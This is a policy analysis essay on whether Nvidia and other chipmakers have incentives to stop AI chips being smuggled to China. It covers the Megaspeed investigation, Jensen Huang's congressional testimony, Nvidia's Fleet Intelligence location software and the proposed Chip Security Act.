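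If Nvidia absorbs the 25% tariff on a $30,000 chip, its profit falls from $22,500 to $15,000, so it earns a third less from a licensed sale to China than from a sale to a smuggler's front company in Malaysia. But buyers may bear part of the tariff. Kress said that the H200 shipments lowered Nvidia's overall margin, although she did not give the reason.

Scarcity gives Nvidia a reason to accept a lock now, but it may not give it a reason to defend the lock later. Because hardware features take years to develop and chips stay in use for years more, a lock that Nvidia agrees to during a shortage could need its most expensive repairs during a glut. Nvidia's commitments to buy from its suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of a regulatory filing. If demand fell, Nvidia would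 have to find buyers for a huge number of chips, and turning away any buyer would become costly. Its interest in the mining limiter seems to have faded similarly once gaming cards were no longer scarce.

### Do controls build up Huawei?

Huang spent months lobbying for sales to China, even though the blocked sales seem to have cost little, partly because he was thinking about the market several years ahead. In April 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding China was "a disservice to our country", Technopolis News reported.

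Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang argues that Chinese developers who can't buy Nvidia chips will adapt their programs to chips from Huawei, China's leading AI-chip designer, and other domestic firms. The software for those chips would improve as more people used it, and the revenue would fund better designs. Huawei could then sell its chips and software abroad, and US policy would have helped create a competitor to Nvidia. Huang said in May 2025 that Nvidia's share of China's AI-chip market had fallen from 95% to about 50% in four years, and he called the controls a failure. James reported in August 2026 that domestic chips were taking over the Chinese market.

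Supporters of the controls reply that China was trying to replace foreign chips long before 2022. It set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014 and made semiconductors a priority in its Made in China 2025 plan a year later. They also argue that Huawei's output is limited more by manufacturing than by demand, since the US and its allies restrict the equipment and memory it needs. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Huawei already sells all it can make, so extra demand would do little for it, while every Nvidia chip sold to China would add to the computing power that the controls are supposed to limit.

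Washington allowed sales of the H200, and Beijing still kept most of the chips out of the mainland. This suggests that the Chinese government would protect Huawei's market even without US controls, in which case the controls can't be responsible for all of Huawei's growth. But the controls may have hardened that policy, because a country that has lost access to a supplier once has good reason not to depend on it again. The manufacturing limits on chip supply are also temporary, and the lost Chinese customers would matter more to chipmakers if those limits eased.

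Huang's argument is about legal exports, so it doesn't justify tolerating smuggling, but it gives Nvidia a private reason to mind smuggling less, because smuggled chips take potential customers away from Huawei. Nvidia would presumably never say so, and its published accounts wouldn't show it.

### Could a location check drive away lawful customers?

On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Nvidia said it would resume H20 sales, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain alleged security risks in the chip. The regulator cited calls by US lawmakers for tracking in exported chips, and claims by American experts that Nvidia already had mature technology for locating its chips and shutting them down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had any back door. Its security chief, David Reber, wrote a few days later that kill switches would be a gift to hackers.

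Chinese officials were soon discouraging companies from buying the H20. It is hard to tell how much fear of tracking contributed. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had just said on television that the US aimed to sell China enough to get its developers "addicted" to American technology, which reportedly offended senior officials, and the Chinese government also wanted companies to buy domestic chips. China later admitted some H200s after Nvidia had announced its optional monitoring software, so fear of tracking evidently did not rule out all purchases. Still, a proposal in Congress was enough to cause Nvidia trouble in its largest restricted market before any compulsory check existed.

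Buyers elsewhere may have similar worries. Nvidia's sales for national AI projects, mostly through regional neoclouds, more than tripled in the year to July 2026. A government that pays for its own data centre to avoid depending on American cloud companies may not want its chips reporting to an American server. A location check can work without sending any of the customer's data, but the customer has to trust that the software does nothing else and that a later update won't add a way to switch the chip off.

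These lost sales could cost far more than the check, whose servers cost perhaps $12.5 million a year. Nvidia's sales to AI clouds, industry and other enterprises were $47.5 billion in the October quarter, so losing 1% of them would cut revenue by about $475 million a quarter. If the check also stopped 225,000 smuggled chips a year, half of the two-year estimate, Nvidia would lose another $5 billion of annual profit on the invented margins above. Both losses shrink to almost nothing while other customers are waiting for the chips. In a normal market, though, they are the main cost of the lock, which explains how a chipmaker could object strongly to a feature that costs it so little to build.

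A rule that applied to every American chipmaker would reduce the loss, because customers who disliked the check could not switch to AMD. Those customers could still switch to a Chinese supplier if one had spare chips.

### What does Nvidia risk by doing nothing?

Nvidia has reason to stop diversion because of several possible losses, most of which are hard to estimate. It is unlikely to be prosecuted for a scheme it doesn't know about, but a bad enough scandal could lead Congress to pass a stricter law than the Chip Security Act. DJI once similarly feared drone rules that would shrink its market.

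The government can also refuse licences. Nvidia needs them for China and for some other countries that want to buy large numbers of chips, so refusal is a bigger threat than the $2.4 billion of H200 sales suggests. It is less clear how willing officials would be to refuse them. *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, published by The Information, cites three people who said Kessler had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. The government also collects a quarter of the value of each permitted sale, which gives it some reason to keep those sales going.

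Reputation could be worth more than all of this. A company that earns $65.3 billion in one quarter is worth trillions of dollars, so a 1% fall in its share price costs shareholders more than the entire estimated revenue from smuggling. In November 2026 Nvidia's shares fell 18.5% over a week of questions about export controls, as O'Shei (2026) noted in *NVIDIA replaces Jensen Huang as export scrutiny mounts*. The fall may not have been a penalty for lax enforcement, because the same week brought reports of affairs that led to Huang's resignation, one of them with the head of a company under investigation over chip smuggling. Combs (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang 'honoured to return' to Nvidia* that the shares jumped by about 30% at the market's opening when he returned, although the investigation was still going on. Investors seem to have cared more about losing Huang than about chip smuggling.

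The scandal led Nvidia's board to set up a committee to oversee national security and export controls, which gives some directors a personal stake in avoiding another scandal.

### How do other companies' stakes differ?

AMD sells far fewer AI chips than Nvidia, but the 2025 licence rule hurt it about as much relative to its revenue. AMD took a charge of about $800 million for the MI308, a chip it had made for China, and for both companies the charge was roughly a tenth of a quarter's revenue. AMD gains if Nvidia alone adds a location check that customers dislike, and it has less to lose than Nvidia does if Huawei displaces Nvidia in China. AMD also has more to gain than Nvidia from any single large order, which may make a suspicious one harder to refuse.

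Server makers buy the chips, build them into machines and often deal with the customer directly. They see more of a suspicious order than Nvidia does and earn much less from it. On a hypothetical $300 million order, a server maker with a 10% margin earns $30 million. If $240 million of the order goes to Nvidia for chips, Nvidia earns $180 million at its usual 75% margin. A server maker therefore gives up little by refusing the order, and it would be ruined if Nvidia stopped supplying it. Its salesperson may still want the sale, because the commission is a large sum for one person and the company bears most of the punishment.

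Large cloud companies have little reason to let chips leave their data centres, because they earn money by renting them out for years. They bought $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data-centre products in the October quarter, more than half of the total. A location check costs them almost nothing and would help them notice a theft. Their interests conflict with export restrictions over who rents the chips, because a Chinese company can use a chip in Malaysia without moving it. In November 2026 the US began requiring licences for advanced chips in foreign data centres that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies. A location check would not help enforce that rule, because every chip would be where its owner said it was. A small neocloud has less reason to keep its chips if a smuggler offers more than it could earn in rent.

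Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and has mostly kept them in its own data centres. It would bear the loss if one went missing, and it could check on them without asking a customer's permission, so its interest in keeping track of them is close to the public's. If Google sold TPUs in large numbers for other firms to install, as it was reported to be discussing with Meta in late 2025, it would have the same problem as Nvidia, whose customers own the chips. A chipmaker's incentives therefore depend on who owns its chips after they leave the factory, and it can keep ownership by leasing them instead of selling them.

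## How have AI chipmakers acted when asked to police where their chips go?

If Nvidia's effort follows its financial interest, it should take great care with restrictions its own sales depend on and less with those that only reduce sales. The record since 2022 fits that fairly well. But US officials also told Nvidia little of what they suspected about its customers, so its incentives can't explain everything that went wrong.

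### Chips built to fit the limits

The first US controls on AI chips, in October 2022, covered a chip only if it reached two thresholds, one for computing speed and one for how fast it could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 reached both. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which computed just as fast but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second, below the threshold of 600. The H800 followed in 2023, with the computing speed of the H100 and a similarly slow connection.

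Both chips were legal to sell. A slow connection matters most when thousands of chips train one model together, because they have to keep sharing results, but good engineers can reduce the slowdown. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the limit on data exchange and relied on computing performance, which brought the A800 and H800 under control. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored 2,368 on the government's measure of performance, about 15% of the H100's score and just under the 2,400 at which a lighter tier of controls began. But its memory was faster than the H100's, and memory speed matters a lot for running trained models. AMD also designed a weakened chip, but in early 2024 US officials reportedly told it that the chip was still too powerful to sell without a licence.

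In December 2023, Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned that if a company redesigned a chip around a cut-off so that it could still do AI work, she would control the new chip the next day. Nvidia could nevertheless sell the H20 without a licence until April 2025. Huang said Nvidia worked closely with officials to make chips that complied. His defence had some merit, since a numerical limit gives companies a reason to design up to it, and the government could have chosen a lower number. But DeepSeek's use of the H800 suggests that Raimondo was also right to worry about redesigned chips.

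The A800 and H800 also had a hardware lock that capped their connection speed. When the A800 came out, Nvidia said that nobody could program it to exceed the limit. Nvidia's right to sell the chip depended on this being true, and there is no well-known case of anyone restoring the full speed. The mining limiter did much worse, but its task was harder, since a fixed speed cap is fairly easy to build into a chip.

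### What has Nvidia said about smuggling?

In May 2025, Huang said at a trade show in Taiwan that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". He argued that Nvidia's newest systems weighed nearly two tons, so nobody could carry one off in a backpack, and that customers knew the rules and monitored themselves. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026) quotes the "no evidence" statement against him.

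The servers' weight was a poor argument against the risk of smuggling. Freight companies move two-ton loads every day, and smugglers could also buy the same chips in much smaller servers. Three months earlier, Singapore had publicly charged three men with fraud over about $390 million of servers that may have contained Nvidia chips and had gone on to Malaysia, though the charges were unproven.

More evidence of smuggling emerged after Huang's remark in May 2025. That December, US prosecutors in Texas announced that a businessman and his company had pleaded guilty in a smuggling case. The scheme had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. By November 2026, prosecutors had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations, according to a joint statement by the Commerce Department and the Department of Justice (2026). The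 estimate of more than 450,000 smuggled chips also came after the remark, so it isn't evidence of what Huang should have known in 2025.

Nvidia also responded to reports of smuggling in 2025 by calling building a data centre from smuggled chips a losing proposition, because it gives service and support only for authorised products. Refusing support costs Nvidia little and deters some buyers, but evidently not all.

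In August 2026 prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, charged nine people with illegally selling AI servers to Chinese customers. According to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026), prosecutors allege that a senior Nvidia manager in Taiwan, surnamed Zhang, was the "central figure" in a scheme involving 130 servers built around Nvidia's B300 chip. Some of the other defendants worked for Super Micro. This is the first known indictment of an Nvidia employee over illegal exports, and the allegations have not yet been tested in court.

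At the usual eight chips per server, the Taiwan case involves about 1,040 chips, a tiny share of the estimated total. A conviction would show that Nvidia's checks on customers can fail when someone inside the company gains from a sale, but not that Nvidia as a company wanted the chips to reach China. Such failures are one reason to want a check that does not rely on sales staff.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, changed his position in December 2026. On 1 December he told two House committees under oath that he had seen reports of smuggling and did not deny them. Two days later he told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said smuggling was too complex for any one company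 to stop. He also said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them.

Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang in her opening statement of lying to the public and to investors to justify sales to China (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). Huang denied lying and said he had believed that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, was not diverting chips. That reply covered only one customer, while his 2025 remark covered all of them. He may have meant in 2025 only that Nvidia's own checks had found nothing. If so, he should have said that, because Nvidia had no way of knowing where most of its chips had gone.

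### Megaspeed

Nvidia had much better access to Megaspeed than to a typical buyer at the end of a resale chain. Megaspeed split from a Chinese gaming business in 2023 and became an official Nvidia cloud partner. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told the House committees that neither Megaspeed's lack of revenue nor its ownership had raised concerns when Nvidia reviewed it as a prospective customer, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia lawyer says Megaspeed raised no 'red flags' during customer review* (2026). Although many young companies have no revenue, one that buys AI chips on a large scale must be getting the money from somebody, and a seller worried about diversion would want to know who was providing it.

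The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 after noticing signs of possible diversion, according to the joint statement. In May 2025 the department's investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. The statement gives only the month, so the request may have come before or after Huang's remark about diversion. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. That month, BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

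Nvidia stresses that it stopped selling to Megaspeed voluntarily. Megaspeed was not on the Entity List, a US blacklist of foreign buyers, and the government had not sent Nvidia an "is informed" letter, which formally notifies a company that it needs a licence to supply a particular customer. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that both parties in Congress now want to know what the government told Nvidia. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, asked why the administration had not passed on its concerns. If officials had suspected Megaspeed since 2024, they let Nvidia keep supplying it for months without a formal warning.

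Nvidia has given more than one reason for halting sales to Megaspeed. Mollman reported that Huang told the Senate the halt followed inspections of Megaspeed's data centres, where Nvidia's inspectors felt that Megaspeed wanted to keep them away from some of the boxes. Two days earlier, according to the House committee's Republican majority, Huang could not recall why the sales stopped. A few months before, Teter had reportedly told a White House official that Nvidia cut Megaspeed off because of bad publicity around its former chief executive. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026), a summary of Bloomberg's reporting, attributes that account to a person familiar with the call.

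More than one of these reasons could be true, and Huang may have refreshed his memory between the two hearings. But a customer hiding boxes from inspectors is a much stronger warning of diversion than bad press. Huang's explanation is also hard to reconcile with Nvidia's statement to Bloomberg in mid-November 2025 that its inventory checks had found everything where it should be. Nvidia also said then that it had asked the government whether it needed to cut off Megaspeed and was told no.

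The halt does not seem to have kept new chips from Megaspeed. According to Malaysian trade records, the company imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in November 2025, five months after the block began. They were worth about $787 million, or roughly $45,000 each. Nvidia says the Commerce Department has since allowed it to send Megaspeed parts and replacements, but 17,544 chips seems too many to be spares. Nvidia had begun shipping the GB300 in quantity only that summer, so few of these chips could have been in storage since before June. Most likely, a server maker or reseller supplied them. If so, Nvidia's refusal to sell does little unless the companies it supplies also refuse.

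The imports don't prove diversion, because a chip in a Malaysian data centre is where its paperwork puts it, and its owner could generally rent it to a Chinese company until the rules changed in November 2026. What worries investigators more is hardware that nobody can find:

- Nvidia gave US officials a count of the chips Megaspeed had bought through its hardware partners, and Bloomberg found that the count was 50,000 too low.
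- Nvidia told Washington that it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware. Nvidia declined to comment on this.
- In December 2025 Nvidia said it had checked more warehouses holding the missing equipment, without saying how many chips it found.

The Next Web, which published Stanciuc's article, had not verified Bloomberg's findings itself. If those findings are right, Nvidia either counted badly or relied on what Megaspeed and its partners reported. According to the article, Megaspeed was still an official cloud partner in November 2026, more than a year after Nvidia stopped selling to it.

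Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026), drawing on unnamed officials in The New York Times, reports that in August 2025 Nvidia's lawyer, Teter, emailed BIS staff about the inquiry. He said he had permission from Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, but the staff declined to meet him, and Kessler told them to handle the case "strictly by the book". Companies often contact officials who are investigating their customers, and what Teter wanted from the meeting is not publicly known.

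The investigations are still open. US prosecutors have announced no charges over Megaspeed, and a Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). But the department has subpoenaed Nvidia as a witness (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia’s Tim Teter faces Congress as DOJ subpoenas Nvidia as a witness*). In Singapore, police found too little evidence to accuse Megaspeed's former chief executive of offences over suspected false declarations about server purchases, but warned her for giving inaccurate information that played down her role. They are still investigating the company and six other people (The Straits Times, 2026, *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024*). Megaspeed says its business is lawful. Huang told senators that Nvidia was still looking into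 Megaspeed's affiliates, some of which it had learned about from recent news reports.

### Did the industry think tracking was possible?

In May 2025, legislators introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require some way of detecting diversion. That August, Nvidia published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which argues that a switch for disabling chips remotely would be a permanent flaw that hackers could exploit. It compares such a switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. It also cites the Clipper chip, a 1993 US government project that offered strong encryption but gave the authorities a way to read the messages. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and the project failed.

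The Clipper chip supports Nvidia's argument less well than the company suggests. In 1994, Matt Blaze of AT&T published the chip's best-known flaw, which let users keep the encryption while shutting the government out. The chip is therefore a better example of owners defeating a built-in control than of criminals exploiting one. Nvidia also says little in its statement about location checks, which can work without the ability to switch a chip off. It does approve there of optional monitoring software that customers control, and it soon began offering such software.

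In December 2025 Nvidia confirmed that it was developing the software that became Fleet Intelligence. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns*, the program collects data on the health and inventory of a customer's chips and can estimate a chip's location by timing messages between the customer's system and Nvidia's servers. The estimate is about as precise as those of ordinary internet location services. Nvidia planned to support its Blackwell chips first, because they provide better evidence than older chips that their hardware and software haven't been altered. The company presented the software as a tool for managing data centres and did not then formally confirm that the software could locate chips.

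Three months later the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But in November 2026 Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had reacted to the technical requirements with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

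Foster wants the bill to pass, he has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions. Still, his account is believable because Nvidia had already built something similar. The trade group also represents companies with less tracking experience, and a smaller member might struggle to meet a requirement that Nvidia could. That would justify arguing for more time or an exemption, but not casting doubt on the whole idea when the group's most important member in this market was working on a version of it.

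On 30 November, Nvidia announced that Fleet Intelligence would be compulsory for foreign neoclouds. After that, it could hardly call the basic idea infeasible, whatever it had thought in March.

### What can optional software detect?

A program that customers choose to install can find problems for those who want them found. A cloud company can use it to detect that an employee has stolen a server, or that a chip it thought was in Johor is responding from somewhere else. Nvidia can see which chips in a participating data centre have moved or stopped reporting.

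The software can't locate a chip unless the owner installs it, which a smuggler has no reason to do, and it can't track a server that is switched off on its way to China. An owner also controls the computer that runs the software and could try to feed it false information, although replies signed by the chip itself are harder to fake. Like any location check, the software also can't detect when a Chinese company rents a chip that stays outside China.

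Optional software can still help indirectly, because chips that never report are worth a closer look. It helps less if many honest customers don't install it. Suppose Nvidia sells 100,000 chips in a region and smugglers take 5,000 of them, none of which report. Those 5,000 stand out only if most of the other 95,000 do report.

| | Honest chips that stay silent | Smuggled chips | Smuggled share of silent chips |
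|---|---|---|---|
| Optional, 80% of honest chips enrolled | 19,000 | 5,000 | 21% |
| Compulsory, 98% of honest chips enrolled | 1,900 | 5,000 | 72% |

These numbers are invented, but they show why making the program compulsory matters even though smugglers will ignore the rule. About one in five silent chips an inspector visited would be smuggled under the optional program, compared with almost three in four under the compulsory one. Nvidia would also need an accurate list of which customer should have which chip, and Megaspeed is a reason to doubt that it has one.

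### How much effort has Nvidia made?

| Sign of effort | What Nvidia did | How the sign could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Made Blackwell chips better at proving that nobody has altered them | Cloud customers want this for their own security |
| Staff | Created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and a board committee on export controls | New titles cost little, and these followed a scandal |
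| Inspections | Visited data centres about Megaspeed's chips | Two of the eight operators said they had none |
| Speed of response | Stopped selling to Megaspeed about a month after investigators asked for records | The government noticed the problem first |
| Compulsory updates | Kept its tracking software optional for about a year | The customers who enrol early are probably the least likely to smuggle |
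| Bans | Kept its block on Megaspeed in place | Megaspeed imported more chips anyway |
| Lawsuits | Brought no known suit against a smuggler | US prosecutors were already pursuing the biggest cases |

Most of the stronger signs of action date from after 12 November 2026, when Huang resigned as chief executive. Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some customers 18 days later, and Huang announced on 3 December that the chief security officer would report directly to him. Nvidia seems to have acted when its reputation was suddenly at risk. *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (Dent, 2026) reports that US officials had pointed to gaps in its checks on customers in October, before the scandal broke.

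Nvidia was probably doing more earlier than outsiders could see. Huang testified that it already had a global team reviewing sales and looking for warning signs. Nobody outside the company hears when that team turns away a suspicious buyer, but a mistake like Megaspeed may come before Congress. Nvidia could make this work more visible by publishing how many orders it refuses, without naming the customers.

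Nvidia's halt of sales to Megaspeed is the best evidence that it would give up business without a government order. It may not have given up much, however, because during a shortage another customer would probably have bought the chips instead.

### Do other explanations fit better?

Huang blames the length of the resale chain. He told the Senate that smuggling happened after Nvidia had sold its chips to computer makers, and that the end users were hard to know because "they're not my customers". This explains a lot, including why Nvidia's count of Megaspeed's purchases through partners could be so wrong. It is a weaker explanation for Megaspeed itself, a partner whose data centres Nvidia inspected. If Nvidia can't track its chips past the first buyer, it has more reason to want a check that works from the chip.

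The fear of security flaws has some basis. Hackers who stole Nvidia's data in 2022 released two of its code-signing certificates, which mark software as Nvidia's own, and other criminals used them to disguise malware. A remote off-switch would make a similar theft far more dangerous. But this fear can't easily explain why Nvidia waited until November 2026 to make its tracking software compulsory for anyone. The software's security risks had not suddenly fallen that month, but leaving it optional had become much riskier politically. Nvidia's worry about customers who distrust American tracking, especially in China, explains the wait better.

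A company also arguably has few legal powers abroad. Nvidia can't search a warehouse in Malaysia or compel anyone to answer questions, and even BIS inspected Megaspeed with the Singaporean authorities. Nvidia has usually obeyed quickly when the government gave it a clear instruction. In August 2022 officials told it by letter that it needed a licence to send the A100 and H100 to China, and it disclosed the order to investors within days, but it had no such letter about Megaspeed.

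The law may discourage a chipmaker from looking too closely, since what it knows about a customer's plans affects its liability. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026), the chairmen of the two House committees accused Huang of "willful blindness" to his role in national security. But Nvidia inspected Megaspeed's data centres and stopped selling after what it saw there, which a company determined not to know would be unlikely to do.

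Even without police powers, Nvidia could have required server makers to honour its "no sell" list, ended Megaspeed's partner status and made tracking a term of sale well before November 2026. Huang warned the Senate that some customers or countries might not accept Fleet Intelligence, but while chips are scarce, Nvidia can refuse those buyers and sell to someone else.

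## Can law or money make a vendor defend a lock that costs it sales?

Nvidia made its tracking software compulsory for some customers only after a scandal, so outside pressure can evidently change a chipmaker's behavior. Without waiting for a scandal, a government can fine a vendor whose lock fails, order the vendor to include a lock, arrange independent tests or reward a lock that holds. But a vendor that gains from a break will look for the cheapest way to satisfy the government, and a sham lock will do that until somebody notices it doesn't work.

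### Making the vendor pay

In 1980 a New York court ruled in favour of Dorothy Judd, a Citibank customer who denied making cash-machine withdrawals on her account. The court would not treat the bank's computer records as conclusive. British banks insisted that their systems could not be wrong, which helped them leave losses with their customers, as they did with disputed card payments.

In *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001), the security engineer Ross Anderson noted that US banks suffered less fraud than European banks while spending less on security. He thought British banks had grown careless because they could dismiss complaints, while US banks had to spend their money on measures that reduced losses. If so, liability made banks spend more effectively as well as take more care. The Gordon–Loeb model leaves this effect out because it assumes that a given amount of spending always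 buys a firm the same protection.

British banks also controlled the evidence. John Munden, a policeman, complained to the Halifax building society about six withdrawals that he denied making, and in 1994 a court convicted him of attempted fraud. He won his appeal in 1996 after the Halifax refused to let his expert examine its computer systems. Few customers could win a claim against a bank that wouldn't let them examine its systems.

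US export law gives chipmakers a similar advantage. A chipmaker's liability for a reseller's smuggling depends on what the chipmaker knew, and the chipmaker holds much of the evidence. Huang told senators that Nvidia had complied with export controls, as Mollman reported, although he accepted that smuggling was happening. Under the current rules, Nvidia could have complied even if its chips were smuggled.

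BIS expects exporters to ask about warning signs, such as a data centre that can't show it has enough electricity and cooling to run the chips. A company can comply cheaply by asking every customer to sign a promise and keeping it on file. The duty also depends on officials enforcing it. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* reports one House member's demand that the government enforce a Biden-era rule requiring chipmakers to vet their customers.

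The maximum civil penalty for an export violation is the greater of about $375,000 and twice the value of the transaction. Criminal penalties reach $1 million per violation and, for individuals, 20 years in prison. In the earlier example of a $300 million order, Nvidia earned $180 million from $240 million of chips, so its largest civil fine would be $480 million. If Nvidia had chips to spare and cared only about money, it would refuse the order only if it saw more than a 37.5% chance of paying the full fine. During a shortage, a much smaller chance would be enough to make it refuse.

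Fines can be far below the maximum. In 2023 the hard-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling Huawei about $1.1 billion of drives without licences, when the maximum was about $2.2 billion. BIS estimated that the penalty was more than twice Seagate's profit on those sales. A company that expected such a fine would break even if its chance of being caught were slightly under half. A $300 million fine would equal less than six hours of Nvidia's revenue.

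BIS can also cut a company off from American technology. In 2018 it did this to ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, which stopped its main operations within weeks. ZTE then paid $1 billion and accepted for 10 years a compliance team chosen by the Commerce Department. The government could hardly treat Nvidia the same way without depriving American AI companies of chips.

Congress could instead charge the chip's designer a fixed sum for every chip found in a restricted country, whatever the designer knew. This would remove the designer's advantage in not checking where its chips go. The fewer chips investigators find, the larger the charge must be. On the earlier invented figures, a diverted chip earns Nvidia $22,500 when chips are plentiful. To cancel that gain, the charge must be $225,000 per chip found if investigators find one diverted chip in ten, or $45,000 if they find half.

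Charging the designer would punish it for crimes committed by strangers several sales away. Nvidia could pass the cost to server makers through its contracts, which might help because server makers see more of a suspicious order. But a front company with no assets would never pay. The charge would also give Nvidia a reason to keep quiet about missing chips, much as the British banks protected themselves by keeping their systems closed. Charging less for chips that the vendor reports first would lessen this problem, and BIS already reduces penalties for companies that disclose their own violations.

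### Ordering the vendor to include a lock

The campaign against phone theft is an encouraging precedent for a compulsory lock. In 2013 George Gascón, San Francisco's district attorney, and Eric Schneiderman, New York's attorney general, pressed the industry to let owners disable stolen phones. Samsung offered to install software for this, but Gascón said that US carriers had refused it. He said emails between Samsung and the software's developer suggested that the carriers feared losing income from theft insurance. The carriers' trade group argued that hackers could use a kill switch to disable other people's phones.

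Apple introduced its own lock, Activation Lock, in September 2013. The following August, California passed a law requiring a lock on phones made from July 2015. The lock had to survive a factory reset, and the phone had to prompt its owner to turn it on during set-up. A vendor therefore could not comply with a lock that anyone could wipe or that few owners would find. A seller that broke the law risked a fine of $500 to $2,500 per phone, enough to erase the profit on the sale.

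Officials in New York, San Francisco and London announced in February 2015 that iPhone thefts had fallen by 25% in New York and 40% in San Francisco in the year after Apple's lock appeared, and that smartphone thefts in London had halved. California's law had not yet taken effect, so it can't have caused those falls. Other crime was also changing, and US carriers had begun sharing a list of stolen phones.

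The best evidence that the lock worked comes from comparing brands. In New York, robberies involving Apple products fell by 19% in the first five months of 2014 compared with a year earlier, while thefts of Samsung phones rose by more than 40%. Some thieves probably switched brands, so the fall in Apple robberies likely overstates how many thefts the lock prevented. The lock also did not end phone theft for good. London recorded about 80,000 phone thefts in 2024, a quarter more than in 2023, and criminals ship many stolen phones to China, where they can sell the parts.

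The law probably helped mainly by getting slower companies to adopt the lock and making it a default. Phone owners also wanted the lock and would complain if it failed, whereas AI-chip smugglers want the lock on their chips to fail, and their customers won't report it.

### What would the Chip Security Act require?

Eight House members from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Bill Foster, the Democratic cosponsor, had planned to go further and stop unlicensed chips from starting up, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. American Compass, a conservative think tank that supports the Act, reported that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it 42–0 in March 2026. In August, Semafor reported that the White House opposed the Act and two other chip bills.

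On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach all three bills to the annual defence bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico as saying this was the first time he had signalled support. House and Senate leaders had already agreed, and Scott's was the last approval needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act will probably become law. But negotiators had not released the final text by 4 December, and its terms may differ from earlier versions.

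The most detailed recent proposal is *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, offered to the House defence bill in June. It would require every covered AI chip sent abroad to have a mechanism that allows "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted it. The Commerce Department would have 210 days to report to Congress on possible mechanisms, 270 days to propose rules and a year to make them final, after which the requirement would apply. Commerce could choose different mechanisms for different regions and companies.

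| Mechanism the amendment allows | A cheap way to comply | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic audits or inventories on site | Give plenty of warning and count boxes without switching the machines on | An inspector who arrives unannounced and makes randomly chosen chips prove their identity |
| Periodic statements from a US-headquartered company, or another that Commerce considers reliable, that all chips are accounted for | Copy the previous inventory | An outside auditor who compares the statement with sales and repair records |
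| Location checks based on reply times | Enrol willing customers and treat silent chips as faulty | Someone with a full list of exported chips who investigates the silent ones |
| Anything else that Commerce finds gives "significant confidence" | Submit existing monitoring software with few changes | Testers who try to deceive it |

Large US cloud companies could reasonably use the second option, since the amendment requires them to show that they control the chips continuously. That option would be much weaker for a small neocloud. Rehman, who writes that she has no legal background, points out that the first option requires only "periodic" inspections, and an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move incriminating equipment beforehand. The dummy servers in the Super Micro indictment show that smugglers may prepare even more carefully.

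The Act would give chipmakers a much stronger incentive to include a mechanism, because exporting a covered chip without one would violate export law. It would give them a weaker incentive to keep the mechanism working. Commerce would review the mechanisms after two years and then annually for three more, and each time it would have to estimate the cost of defeating them on a large scale. It could then require better ones, but only when a chip is exported, re-exported or transferred within a country. The amendment contains no explicit duty to repair a broken mechanism on a chip already in a foreign data centre.

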